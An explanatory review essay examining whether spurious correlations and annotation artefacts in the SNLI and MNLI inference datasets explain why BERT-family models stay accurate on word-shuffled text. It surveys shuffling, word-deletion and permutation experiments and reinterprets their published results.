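# Do spurious correlations in natural language inference datasets explain why models succeed on scrambled text?

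## The inference task, its datasets and the puzzle of scrambled text

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the premise, bears on the truth of another, the hypothesis. A system labels each pair as entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Researchers use the task to test language understanding because choosing the correct label seems to require understanding both sentences. Yet language models can learn the task almost as well from sentences with their words in random order as from normal sentences. One explanation is that models rely on spurious correlations in the datasets, which are patterns that predict the correct label but don't depend on how the meanings of the two sentences are related.

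Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, included an example of the task in their instructions to the people who wrote their data. The premise is "Two dogs are running through a field." It entails "There are animals outdoors", because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. It is neutral towards "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which could be true, but the premise doesn't mention puppies or a stick. It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

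The contradiction label depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. A reader who assumes there was only one sinking will label the pair a contradiction, while a reader who allows for two boats will label it neutral. By their account, they mostly solved this problem by tying each pair of sentences to one photograph. The right label is therefore the one that ordinary readers would give on ordinary assumptions, which is a looser standard than logic. This matters later for deciding which evidence is legitimate.

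### How SNLI and MNLI came about

Most of the evidence on scrambled text comes from two large English datasets. The older one is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 sentence pairs. Because workers wrote one caption of each kind for every original, the labels are almost evenly balanced, and always guessing the most frequent label gives an accuracy of only about 34%.

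In this procedure, workers wrote each sentence to fit a label chosen in advance, rather than labeling existing pairs of sentences. If many workers wrote false sentences in the same quick way, that habit would become a sign of contradiction in the data.

A second round of work checked the labels. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people chose a label without knowing the writer's, and the majority among the five labels became the official one. It matched the writer's label in 91.2% of cases. This is reassuring about individual pairs, but it does not test for habits in how the writers composed their sentences. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, later pointed out that such patterns skew the mix of examples towards certain kinds of true, false and undecided sentences, without making any single example wrong.

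*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the other dataset, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), because photo captions cover so little of the language. Captions describe concrete visible scenes and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. MNLI contains about 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. Its premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. The method of collecting hypotheses hardly changed. A worker read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. MNLI could well share any habits that the SNLI procedure encourages.

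Researchers train a model on one part of such a dataset and measure its performance on validation data that it has not seen. They usually keep a separate test set for final scores. SNLI has 550,152 pairs for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing, and no photo caption from the original collection appears in more than one part. MNLI adds a harder check by including only five of its ten genres in the training data. It has a "matched" set with those genres and a "mismatched" set with the other five. But the hypotheses in all of these sets come from the same writing task, so if a model learns a habit of the workers during training, the same habit will raise its score on the validation data.

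### BERT, RoBERTa and models without word order

The models in question are mostly BERT and its relatives. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained a neural network in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining used about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The network learned to predict a selected 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), most of which were hidden, from the text on both sides. It also learned to predict whether one passage followed another in the original. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of a single task and adjusts all of the network's parameters. For NLI, the premise and hypothesis enter as one sequence with a separator between them, and a small new output layer produces a score for each label. The larger version of BERT reached 86.7% accuracy on the matched test set of MNLI, against 82.1% for the best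 earlier model in the same comparison.

RoBERTa has the same basic architecture as BERT but is better trained. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded that BERT's training had ended too early. They trained for longer, used more than 160GB of text instead of 16GB, and dropped the task of judging whether one passage followed another.

Both models have access to word order, through what researchers call position embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for something, and BERT's input at each position is the sum of three of them:

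input at position *i* = embedding of the token + embedding of its sentence (premise or hypothesis) + embedding of position *i*

Shuffling a sentence keeps the same tokens and positions but pairs them differently. The position term lets a transformer distinguish one order from another. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) explains that without this term, the network would treat its input as a "bag of words". Whether the network uses word order depends on training, and it may learn to use it very little if the words alone already predict most labels.

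A bag-of-words model receives which words occur and how often, but not their order, so it cannot distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog". This limits performance on NLI less than might be expected. Williams and colleagues tested a very simple bag-of-words model, which adds up the embeddings of the words in each sentence and compares the two sums. It scored 80.6% on SNLI and 64.8% on the matched part of MNLI. ESIM, which processes word order and was close to the best model available at the time, scored 86.7% and 72.3%. So even before BERT, a model without word order could achieve most of what a good model did on SNLI, and the gap between them was only somewhat larger on MNLI.

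Results from BERT and RoBERTa are outdated as a guide to what language models can do. Current work tests large language models on NLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) reused SNLI and MNLI to evaluate them, and *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests models such as Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. But the spurious-correlation explanation concerns classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on more examples of the same kind. The main evidence about such classifiers still comes from the BERT family, which researchers continue to study. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) again found that a RoBERTa model for SNLI relies substantially on the hypothesis alone.

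### The result and the explanation offered for it

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, reversed the usual test by training a classifier on MNLI examples with shuffled words and testing it on the normal validation data. Its accuracy was 84.56%, compared with 87.31% after normal training.

A difference of 2.75 points is small, given that all word order was removed from the fine-tuning data. The classifier fine-tuned on shuffled sentences also scored about 20 points above the 2017 bag-of-words model, so it probably learned more from them than a crude sum of words. Pretraining may be part of the explanation. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the models in this whole line of work had seen plenty of text in normal order before fine-tuning.

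Gupta and colleagues proposed that large models learn spurious correlations in the training data, citing work on such patterns by Gururangan and colleagues and by Junghyun Min and colleagues (2020). On their conference poster, they defined "spurious" as "unwanted" and described the correlations as based on which words appear, regardless of order. In the paper, they also concluded, more cautiously, that the models do not use the right kind of evidence, or at least not the kind a person would use. These criticisms are not quite the same, because a method can differ from a human reader's and still be sound.

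The explanation contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The datasets contain cues to the label that survive shuffling.
2. These cues are spurious.
3. Models with normal training rely on them.

The 84.56% accuracy is good evidence that cues of some kind survive shuffling, because a classifier could hardly have learned the task from shuffled examples otherwise. It is much weaker evidence that the cues are spurious, because accuracy includes every correct answer, whether the classifier reached it for a good reason or a bad one.

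The classifier trained on shuffled text and the one trained on normal text may rely on different information, even though their scores are close. The second had word order available throughout its training and may have used it. To find out what a normally trained model relies on, researchers have to experiment on that model, for instance by changing a suspected cue and checking whether the prediction changes, or by testing the model on examples where the cue points to the wrong label.

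### Artefacts, spurious correlations and order-free evidence

Much of the discussion runs three ideas together that are worth keeping apart.

An annotation artefact is a pattern that annotators' way of working leaves in a dataset and that helps predict the label. The term comes from Gururangan and colleagues, who traced such patterns to the framing of the writing task. In one of their examples, the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and an SNLI worker wrote a false hypothesis by saying that she was *not* taking money for them. Because negation is an easy way to make a sentence false, negation words became a sign of the contradiction label.

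Whether a correlation is spurious depends on its validity, however it arose. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) sums up the common intuition that spurious correlations are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. The link between negation and contradiction fits this description because, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), it holds in crowdsourced data but not in text from more natural conditions. For example, "The man is asleep" entails "The man is not running", but a classifier that predicts contradiction from the word "not" gets this wrong.

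Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, found that researchers define spurious correlations in several ways. Some call a correlation spurious if there is no apparent reason for it, such as the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI (which probably arises because so many of the photos show dogs). Others call it spurious if it doesn't carry over to new contexts. The strictest definition, from Gardner and colleagues (2021), counts every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, so a sound NLI dataset would have to give each label a probability of one third whatever word the sentence contained. Under the first definition, whether the correlation between "not" and contradiction is spurious is a matter of judgment, and Schwartz and Stanovsky remark that "not" could be seen as a genuine sign of contradiction.

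Eisenstein also considers a causal test, in which one changes the feature, leaves the rest alone, and sees whether the correct label changes. In the review "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment as it was, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Negation is an awkward case for this test, because putting "not" into a hypothesis often changes the correct label. He concludes that neither statistics nor causal analysis will identify negation as spurious without a further argument from knowledge of the task. That seems right, and for NLI the argument is fairly simple. The label is supposed to describe a relation between two sentences, and a rule that goes straight from "not" to contradiction ignores the premise.

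Order-free evidence is a broader category that covers whatever a reader or a model can get from the words of the two sentences without their order, whether or not it is spurious. Negation words belong here, but so does the fact that "dog" occurs in the premise and "animal" in the hypothesis. A person would also use the knowledge that every dog is an animal, and it is just as available after shuffling. This evidence is not spurious, though it does not settle the label by itself, because the rest of the hypothesis may be false. Some artefacts, however, depend on word order. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists two-word phrases such as "going to" as signs of a neutral hypothesis, and shuffling will usually break up a phrase.

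The word "animal" shows how hard the sorting can be. The same 2025 paper lists "an animal" as a spurious stand-in for entailment. Gururangan and colleagues also found "animal" among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI, and suspected that the example about the two dogs had prompted workers to use it. Yet they warned that removing the easy examples might keep a model from learning that a dog is an animal. Whether the cue is spurious depends on how the model uses it. A classifier that answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis contains "animal" exploits an artefact, and will be wrong when the premise is about a man with a guitar. One that first checks the premise for a dog is using the meaning of the words, but both will give the same answer on shuffled sentences about dogs.

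## Models trained on scrambled text and tested on normal text

For the experiment behind the 84.56% figure, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa base, the smaller of the model's two sizes, for three passes through the training data. To scramble a training sentence, they reshuffled its words until no word was still followed by the same word as in the original. For example, "There is no clear beginning and end, it's a continuous cycle" became ", beginning end no there clear 's continuous is a it and cycle." The shuffled examples kept their original labels.

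Besides MNLI and SNLI, they used QQP and MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two texts are paraphrases, and SST-2, where it is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. The paper gives the accuracy after normal training in two places, once next to the results for shuffled training and once in an earlier table of baselines:

| Dataset | Shuffled training (%) | Normal training, same table (%) | Normal training, baseline table (%) |
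|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.56 | 87.31 | 87.31 |
| SNLI | 89.44 | 90.70 | 90.87 |
| QQP | 92.15 | 94.04 | 90.70 |
| MRPC | 84.80 | 89.46 | 89.46 |
| SST-2 | 91.97 | 94.04 | 94.04 |

The last two columns differ for SNLI and QQP. This looks like a copying error, since the baseline for QQP (90.70) appears in the SNLI row and the baseline for SST-2 (94.04) in the QQP row. If the baseline table is right, shuffled training beat normal training on QQP by 1.45 points. That would be odd enough to cast doubt on the shuffled figure too, so QQP is best left out of the argument. MNLI has the same baseline in both tables, and the gap for SNLI is small with either baseline (1.26 or 1.43 points).

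On MNLI, the classifier trained on shuffled text keeps about 97% of the normal accuracy. That flatters it a little, because guessing among three labels already gives about 33.3%. Counting only the gain over chance, it keeps

(84.56 − 33.33) / (87.31 − 33.33) = 51.23 / 53.98 ≈ 95%

The same calculation for SNLI gives about 97.5%. But the error rate on MNLI rises from 12.69% to 15.44%, an increase of more than a fifth, so word order in the training data does help the model somewhat.

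It is less clear how much word order the shuffling removed. Gupta and colleagues write that they transform only one text in tasks with two input texts, and in their NLI examples that text is the hypothesis. They give no separate rule for the training data, so the premises probably stayed in their normal order. If so, the classifier could still have learned to use the premise's word order.

On their conference poster, Gupta and colleagues also report sorting the words of the training examples alphabetically. They describe the accuracy as "almost same" as after normal training on the five datasets. Sorting is in one respect a cleaner test than shuffling, because two sentences with the same words become identical and no information about their original order survives. It also puts words starting with "a" at the front and words starting with "w" near the end, a pattern that normal text doesn't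 have, but this apparently reduced accuracy very little.

This result can't confirm that models learn spurious correlations, although the poster presents it as confirmation. Understanding why training on scrambled text transfers to normal text helps explain why it can't.

### Why the training transfers

Shuffling leaves a lot of an example untouched. Each sentence keeps the same words, the same number of times, and so it also keeps its length and its overlap with the other sentence. Let φ(*x*) stand for all such information about a sentence pair *x*, and let π(*x*) be the same pair after shuffling. Then

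φ(π(*x*)) = φ(*x*)

If a classifier depends only on φ(*x*), it gives a pair the same probabilities before and after shuffling. Shuffling therefore doesn't change its loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, on any example or on the whole dataset. Any adjustment that reduces the loss on shuffled text reduces it on normal text by exactly the same amount, so the two training sets are equivalent for this classifier.

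RoBERTa also receives the position of each word, so it is not limited to φ(*x*). But in shuffled text the positions are random and add almost no information about the label beyond what the words provide. Training on shuffled text therefore pushes the classifier towards the best prediction it can make from the words alone. On normal text, such a classifier should lose accuracy mainly on the examples where word order decides the label.

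In *Analyzing Compositionality-Sensitivity of NLI Models*, Nie, Wang and Bansal (2018) describe the same division as one between a sentence's set of words and the rules that combine those words into a meaning. A perfect NLI model would use both, while a bag-of-words model would use only the words. They place real models in between, with access to many of the words' features but few of the rules.

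None of this depends on whether the evidence in φ(*x*) is spurious. If the hypothesis about pets on a couch becomes "couch the sitting a pets on are", a reader can still see that it contradicts the premise about the two running dogs. A classifier that has only learned that workers often put couches into false captions will give the same answer. Shuffling the training text preserves both kinds of evidence equally well.

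The experiment therefore shows that a model can reach 84.56% accuracy on MNLI from a training signal with little or no word order. It does not show that the signal is spurious or that a normally trained model ignores word order. Gupta and colleagues compare only the two classifiers' accuracies, not how often they give the same answer. If the two never made mistakes on the same examples, they would disagree on about 28% of the validation data, the sum of their error rates (12.69% and 15.44%).

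RoBERTa was pretrained on normal text, so it may still use word order to some extent in the validation data, even though word order didn't help during fine-tuning. So 84.56% is not quite the accuracy of a model that works without word order. Better estimates would require experiments that shuffle both sentences, use models without pretraining, or also remove word order at test time.

### Shuffling both sentences, with and without pretraining

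More than two years earlier, Nie and colleagues had already shuffled the words in both sentences of each pair, using models without BERT-style pretraining. They tested ESIM and DR-BiLSTM, a variant of ESIM that uses each sentence when encoding the other. Both models have recurrent layers, which process a sentence word by word and so are well suited to picking up word order. After training on shuffled pairs, ESIM scored 86.79% on the normal validation data of SNLI, against 88.17% after normal training. On the matched part of MNLI, it scored 73.70%, against 76.16%. DR-BiLSTM scored 1.4 points lower on SNLI and 3.6 points lower on MNLI after training on shuffled pairs than after normal training.

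These losses are close to RoBERTa's in the later experiment, so the small gap doesn't depend on leaving the premises in order or on what a model learned about English sentences in pretraining. The shuffled-trained ESIM had never processed an English sentence in its normal order before the test.

Nie and colleagues also built versions of these models that cannot detect word order, by replacing the recurrent layers with layers that process each word separately. After training on normal text, this version of ESIM scored 82.37% on SNLI and 68.98% on MNLI. Both scores are more than four points below those of the ordinary ESIM trained on shuffled text. Neither model could learn anything about English word order from its training, so the difference must come from something else. The likely reason is that recurrent layers let a model interpret each word in the context of the others, even when the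 words are shuffled. If so, the evidence that remains without word order includes combinations of words, and a list of single words associated with each label will capture only part of it.

*Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* reports experiments on RoBERTa models pretrained on 16GB of text. With normal fine-tuning, the model pretrained on normal text scored 86.08% on matched MNLI. When it was fine-tuned instead on text in which no word kept its original position, its accuracy on normal validation data dropped noticeably but stayed above 80%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the words are very useful by themselves and that their order adds something.

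It also raises the possibility that such drops overstate the value of word order. On three other tasks, a model pretrained on shuffled text did better after shuffled fine-tuning than the model pretrained on normal text. The proposed explanation is that the normally pretrained model represents shuffled and normal sentences very differently, so what it learns from one transfers imperfectly to the other. MNLI was not among these tasks, but if the same thing happens there to a lesser degree, switching from one kind of text to another accounts for some of the 2.75 points in Gupta and colleagues' result.

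In a control from the same paper, a RoBERTa model without position embeddings in either pretraining or fine-tuning scored only 63.35% on MNLI, well below the 80% or more that seems achievable from words alone. Part of the reason is probably that this model can't tell which words belong to which sentence. RoBERTa, unlike BERT, has no separate embedding to mark the sentence a word belongs to, so it relies on positions to tell the premise from the hypothesis. Without them, it receives the words of both sentences as a single bag. In the paper's experiments, position embeddings also mattered a great deal for learning in pretraining, even when the word order was random. The 63.35% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a good model can be when it receives the words of the premise and hypothesis separately but without their order.

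A more useful comparison is with a RoBERTa model that had no pretraining. It kept its position embeddings and was trained on normal MNLI examples, but it reached only 65.70%. So a pretrained model fine-tuned on scrambled text does at least 14 points better than one trained from scratch on normal text. This counts against the idea that simple artefacts explain most of the success. The link between negation and contradiction is in the MNLI training data, so a model shouldn't need pretraining to find it. Pretraining more obviously supplies knowledge of how words are related, such as that a dog is an animal. The argument is not conclusive, since pretraining may also help a model pick up subtler artefacts, for example by treating rare words like their common synonyms. The low score may also partly reflect the difficulty of training a large transformer from scratch on a dataset of this size, since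 ESIM, a smaller model, reached 73.70% on shuffled text.

### Taking away word order at test time as well

Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, shuffled the test data along with the training data. They put the text in lower case, removed punctuation and shuffled the words, with a new random order for each pass through the training data. The model could therefore use only which words occurred and how often, in training and at test time. They called the result BoW-BERT, for "bag of words". On the official test sets of MNLI, accuracy changed as follows:

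| Model | Matched, normal text (%) | Matched, shuffled text (%) | Mismatched, normal text (%) | Mismatched, shuffled text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2 | 79.8 | 83.2 | 79.7 |
| RoBERTa | 87.3 | 81.1 | 87.1 | 82.8 |

RoBERTa loses 6.2 points on the matched set in Hessel and Schofield's experiment, compared with 2.75 in that of Gupta and colleagues. The two results are not exactly comparable, because Hessel and Schofield also removed punctuation and used a different set of examples. But the larger loss is what one would expect if a classifier fine-tuned on shuffled text makes some use of word order when tested on normal sentences. About 81% is therefore a better estimate than 84.56% of the accuracy RoBERTa can reach on MNLI with the words alone.

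BoW-BERT's score is still high. An older bag-of-words model, which combines ready-made word embeddings, got 56.0% on the same test set. BoW-BERT did almost 24 points better with no more information about the test sentences. MNLI evidently contains a lot of evidence that doesn't depend on word order, but it takes a strong model to extract it.

Hessel and Schofield also examined where losing word order lowers performance. The clearest drop was on a different task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. BERT's score fell from 50.7 to 14.3, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. For inference, they used a diagnostic set that sorts examples by linguistic phenomenon and is scored on the same scale. BERT's score fell from 31.7 to −4.3 on double negation, as in "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", and from 61.8 to 46.1 on quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

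Other results from the diagnostic set are harder to explain. The score for predicate-argument structure, a broad category that includes who did what to whom, hardly changed (39.2 to 39.1), while the score for lexical semantics, which covers word meanings, fell from 39.7 to 31.5. One would have expected the reverse. Either word order helps the model work out what words mean in context, or scores on these categories are too noisy to support strong conclusions.

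Hessel and Schofield concluded that models like BERT "can readily ignore syntax" when fine-tuned for such tasks. The word "can" matters because BoW-BERT had no syntax to use, so its score doesn't show whether BERT ignores syntax when syntax is present.

### Deleting words, and the difference between enough and used

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, damaged the text in another way. They removed whole classes of words from both sentences of MNLI pairs, such as all the nouns, and kept the rest in order. This is not scrambling, but their design makes it possible to compare what happens when the same information is missing from the training data, from the test data or from both. They fine-tuned BERT-base, which scored 83.74% on the matched validation data with nothing removed. Some of their results were:

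| Words removed | From training only (%) | From test only (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 80.72 | 69.80 | 73.38 |
| Verbs | 81.40 | 73.96 | 76.30 |
| Adverbs | 80.21 | 72.41 | 75.69 |
| All except nouns and verbs | 71.14 | 52.90 | 61.31 |

Removing over three million nouns from the training data lowers BERT's score in the first column by 3 points, about as much as shuffling lowered RoBERTa's. Taken alone, this result might suggest that BERT doesn't need nouns for NLI. By the reasoning on the poster, it would mean that the model learns without considering them.

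The second column shows that the classifier with normal training was relying on nouns, since it loses 14 points when they are removed from the test sentences. Some of that loss may come from unfamiliar input, because this classifier had not been fine-tuned on sentences without nouns. But a classifier that had been fine-tuned on such sentences still scored only 73.38% on them, 10 points below normal. Nouns carry a lot of the evidence, and normally trained models use it, even though a model can learn the task almost as well without seeing any nouns in fine-tuning.

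The classifiers in the first and last columns were both fine-tuned on sentences without nouns. Accuracy was 73.38% when the test sentences also lacked nouns and 80.72% when they included them. Nouns therefore raised accuracy by about 7 points, even though there were none in the fine-tuning data. The ability to use nouns must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning on the remaining words was enough to connect that ability to the three labels. Talman and colleagues suggest that BERT may use what it learned from filling gaps in text during pretraining.

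The same could easily be true of word order. Performance drops slightly when only the training text is shuffled, and drops more when the test text is shuffled too. Nouns show the same pattern more strongly. This is a good reason not to infer that a normally trained model ignores a kind of evidence because another model learns well without it. If a dataset offers several kinds of evidence that mostly agree, a model can do well when any one of them is removed from training, but may still use all of them when they are available.

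Talman and colleagues favour the artefact explanation for their own results. They argue that sentences without nouns often make no sense, so a model that still labels them correctly must be following biases in the data. Their examples don't all support this. In one pair that BERT labelled correctly, the premise is "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis is "Every single is a." Nobody can tell what these sentences are about, but "not all" and "every single" contradict each other, and a careful reader would probably choose the same label. Other correct answers are much harder to justify from the text. BERT correctly chose "neutral" for "The had been found in a in the" and "The that was in the was powdered", perhaps because the hypothesis adds a detail or because of some habit of the workers.

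They also compared MNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), for which workers wrote hypotheses to fool an existing model over three rounds of increasing difficulty. When they removed all nouns from the training data, the accuracy of RoBERTa-large fell from 73.8% to 57.6% on the first round and from 48.9% to 40.3% on the second. On the third it fell only from 44.4% to 41.0%, but it had started not far above chance. They take the larger drops as a sign that ANLI has fewer artefacts, which may well be right given how the dataset was collected. But the premises in the first two rounds come from Wikipedia, where names and other nouns probably decide the label more often than in MNLI, and that alone would make accuracy fall more when nouns are removed.

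### What normal training adds

Examples where the words alone point to the wrong answer test more directly whether normal training teaches a model to use word order. To find them, Nie and colleagues used a simple classifier based only on the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each sentence, and pairs of such words across the two sentences. They selected the validation examples for which the classifier gave a wrong label a probability of at least 70%. SNLI has 999 of these, about a tenth of its validation data. In one, the premise describes someone sitting and the hypothesis says they are "not standing". The words "not", "sitting" and "standing" all suggest a contradiction, but the correct label is entailment.

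On this tenth of SNLI, ESIM scored 55.28% after normal training and 45.49% after training on shuffled text. Always choosing the most common label would have given 43.27%. On matched MNLI, ESIM scored 48.31% and 41.09%. The gaps were larger for DR-BiLSTM on both datasets.

For SNLI, these examples account for most of the overall difference between the two versions of ESIM. A gap of almost 10 points on 999 examples is about 98 correct answers, or about 1 point of accuracy on the whole validation set, where the total gap was 1.38 points. On the other nine tenths of the examples, the two versions are less than half a point apart. A general mismatch between shuffled and normal text would have spread the loss more evenly. The normally trained ESIM had evidently learned something about how words combine in a sentence, but too few validation examples require this knowledge for it to affect the score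 much.

It hadn't learned much, though. Nie and colleagues estimated human accuracy on the same 999 examples at 80.76%, by comparing single annotators' labels with the official ones. That is 25 points above ESIM's accuracy, while humans and ESIM were nearly level on the whole validation set.

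## Normally trained models tested on scrambled text

Researchers can also train a classifier on normal text and scramble only the test sentences. This is a closer test of what normally trained models rely on. If a prediction stays the same after shuffling, the words alone were enough to produce it. Three groups ran such tests at about the same time, and all found that most predictions stay the same. The size of that majority depends a good deal on what one counts.

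### Nine ways to spoil a hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa base on normal text and then altered the validation examples so heavily that, in their view, no label applied. For NLI, they altered only the hypothesis. They used nine alterations in three families.

The first family changes the word order by sorting the hypothesis alphabetically, reversing it, shuffling it, or replacing it with the sorted words of the premise.

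The second family removes words according to their importance. To estimate the importance of word *i*, they multiplied its embedding **t**ᵢ by the gradient of the loss *L*, which measures how the model's error responds to small changes in that embedding:

importance of word *i* ≈ **t**ᵢ · ∇*L*

They then deleted the less important half of the words, replaced that half with random words, or overwrote it with copies of an important word. In a fourth version, they used the most important word of the premise as the whole hypothesis.

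The third family has one member, which uses a simple machine translation system to turn the premise into a new hypothesis. The system is trained only on pairs with a single label, such as entailment. Its output is mostly ungrammatical but contains phrases typical of that label.

Crowdworkers confirmed that the results were hard to understand. They called 94% of the shuffled sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of the normal ones.

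The main measure was agreement, the share of examples where the classifier predicted the same label before and after the alteration. Agreement makes little sense when the new hypothesis is copied from the premise, so for those two cases (marked with an asterisk) the figure is how often the classifier predicted entailment.

| Altered hypothesis | MNLI (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 79.1 | 82.6 |
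| Reversed | 76.9 | 75.1 |
| Shuffled | 79.4 | 81.1 |
| Sorted words of the premise* | 90.5 | 81.3 |
| Half the words deleted | 69.4 | 72.7 |
| Half replaced with random words | 63.0 | 51.9 |
| Half overwritten with an important word | 49.7 | 68.5 |
| One word of the premise* | 80.4 | 83.7 |
| Machine output typical of the label | 57.0 | 65.6 |

Random guessing would give 33.3% in every row. Agreement differs from accuracy because the classifier can make the same mistake on both versions of an example. But it got only 12.69% of the normal MNLI examples wrong, so at least 66.7% of its predictions on shuffled hypotheses (79.4 − 12.69) matched the correct label of the original pair.

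The classifier also gave its chosen label a high average probability, 94.9% on shuffled MNLI hypotheses and 98.3% on normal ones. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods for making such probabilities more realistic, but none lowered agreement by more than about two points.

This was not limited to RoBERTa. Across eleven models tested on MNLI, including two versions of the recurrent model ESIM, average agreement over the four word-order alterations ranged from 74.2% for one of the ESIM models to 82.9% for RoBERTa large.

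The last row of the table comes closest to testing whether the models rely on spurious correlations, and it supports that claim only modestly. If the classifier relied mainly on phrases typical of a label, a hypothesis made of such phrases should produce that label about as reliably as the shuffled original does. On MNLI it falls short by 22 points. The hypothesis's particular words evidently matter, probably because of how they relate to the premise. But 57.0% is well above chance, and the higher figure for SNLI fits the evidence that SNLI has stronger artefacts. The comparison is rough because the translation system may have reproduced the artefacts badly.

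### A hundred permutations of each pair

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) trained several models on normal MNLI examples. They then tested each model on 100 permutations of every pair, shuffling both sentences so that no word stayed in its original position. They dropped pairs with a sentence too short to give 100 different permutations, which removed about a third of the matched MNLI examples and more than 60% of the SNLI ones. Their SNLI results therefore cover only pairs with longer sentences.

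In their terms, a model accepts a permutation if it gives it the correct label of the original pair. Let *p* be the share of an example's 100 permutations that the model accepts. They summarise *p* over the whole dataset in four ways:

- Ω_max is the share of examples with at least one accepted permutation.
- Ω_rand is the share of examples for which *p* is above one third.
- P^c is the average of *p* over the examples that the model got right in normal order.
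- P^f is the average of *p* over the examples that it got wrong in normal order but right in at least one permutation.

The results for RoBERTa large on matched MNLI are easier to judge when compared with two hypothetical models. One is a pure bag-of-words model with the same accuracy on normal text (90.6%), and the other makes a new guess each time. The figures for both models follow from their definitions.

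| Measure | RoBERTa large (%) | Pure bag-of-words model (%) | Random guesser (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ω_max | 98.7 | 90.6 | almost 100 |
| Ω_rand | 79.4 | 90.6 | a little under 50 |
| P^c | 70.7 | 100 | 33.3 |
| P^f | 38.3 | 0 | 33.3 |

The 98.7% highlighted in the abstract is almost no evidence that the model ignores word order, because the chance that a random guesser misses the right label 100 times in a row is only (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion billion. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the measure approaches 100% as the number of permutations grows. They also write that permuting the test sentences can raise accuracy from 90.5% to 98.7%, but picking the right permutation requires already knowing the right label, as they concede when discussing another dataset.

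If anything, the figure suggests that RoBERTa is sensitive to word order. A model that ignored word order would give every permutation the same label as the original, so its Ω_max could not exceed its normal accuracy. RoBERTa's Ω_max is about 8 points higher than its normal accuracy because reordering the words sometimes changes its answer.

P^c is more informative. When RoBERTa large labels a pair correctly in normal order, it gives the same label to 70.7% of the permutations. That is far above chance, but the prediction still changes on nearly 30% of them, so RoBERTa is not a bag-of-words model, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge.

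The four measures also give a rough estimate of accuracy on permuted pairs. Examples that RoBERTa got right in normal order contribute 90.6% × 70.7%, or about 64 points, and the rest add about 3. Accuracy therefore falls from 90.6% to about 67% when the test sentences are permuted. Sinha and colleagues report the reverse experiment in an appendix. The same kind of model, trained on permuted pairs, scored 87.7% on normal text. Permuting the training text therefore lowers accuracy by about 3 points, compared with about 23 for permuting the test text.

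Talman and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed nouns. With scrambled text, the pattern suggests that a normally trained model depends to some extent on word order, or at least on text that looks normal. Hessel and Schofield's RoBERTa reached about 81% when trained and tested on shuffled text, so the words in the permuted pairs contain more evidence than the normally trained model uses, and part of the 23 points must be due to unfamiliar input.

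Some other results also show sensitivity to word order. Models accepted more permutations when only the hypothesis was permuted, which helps explain why Gupta and colleagues' agreement figure is higher than 70.7%. They also accepted more when more of the original neighbouring words stayed together. But the transformer models still gave the correct label 66% of the time for the permutations that preserved the fewest neighbours, so leftover fragments of the original order explain only part of the acceptance. Sinha and colleagues suspect that the models partly reconstruct the sentence from what they have learned about each word's usual neighbours.

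The weaker models behaved more like bag-of-words models. InferSent, an older recurrent model with a normal accuracy of 65.8%, had a P^c of 84.2%. This pattern does not always hold, since the larger RoBERTa had higher agreement than the recurrent models in Gupta and colleagues' comparison.

Sinha and colleagues found similar results in Chinese. A RoBERTa model trained on a Chinese NLI dataset had a P^c of 72.6%. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) points out that most research on scrambled text still covers only English or one other language at a time.

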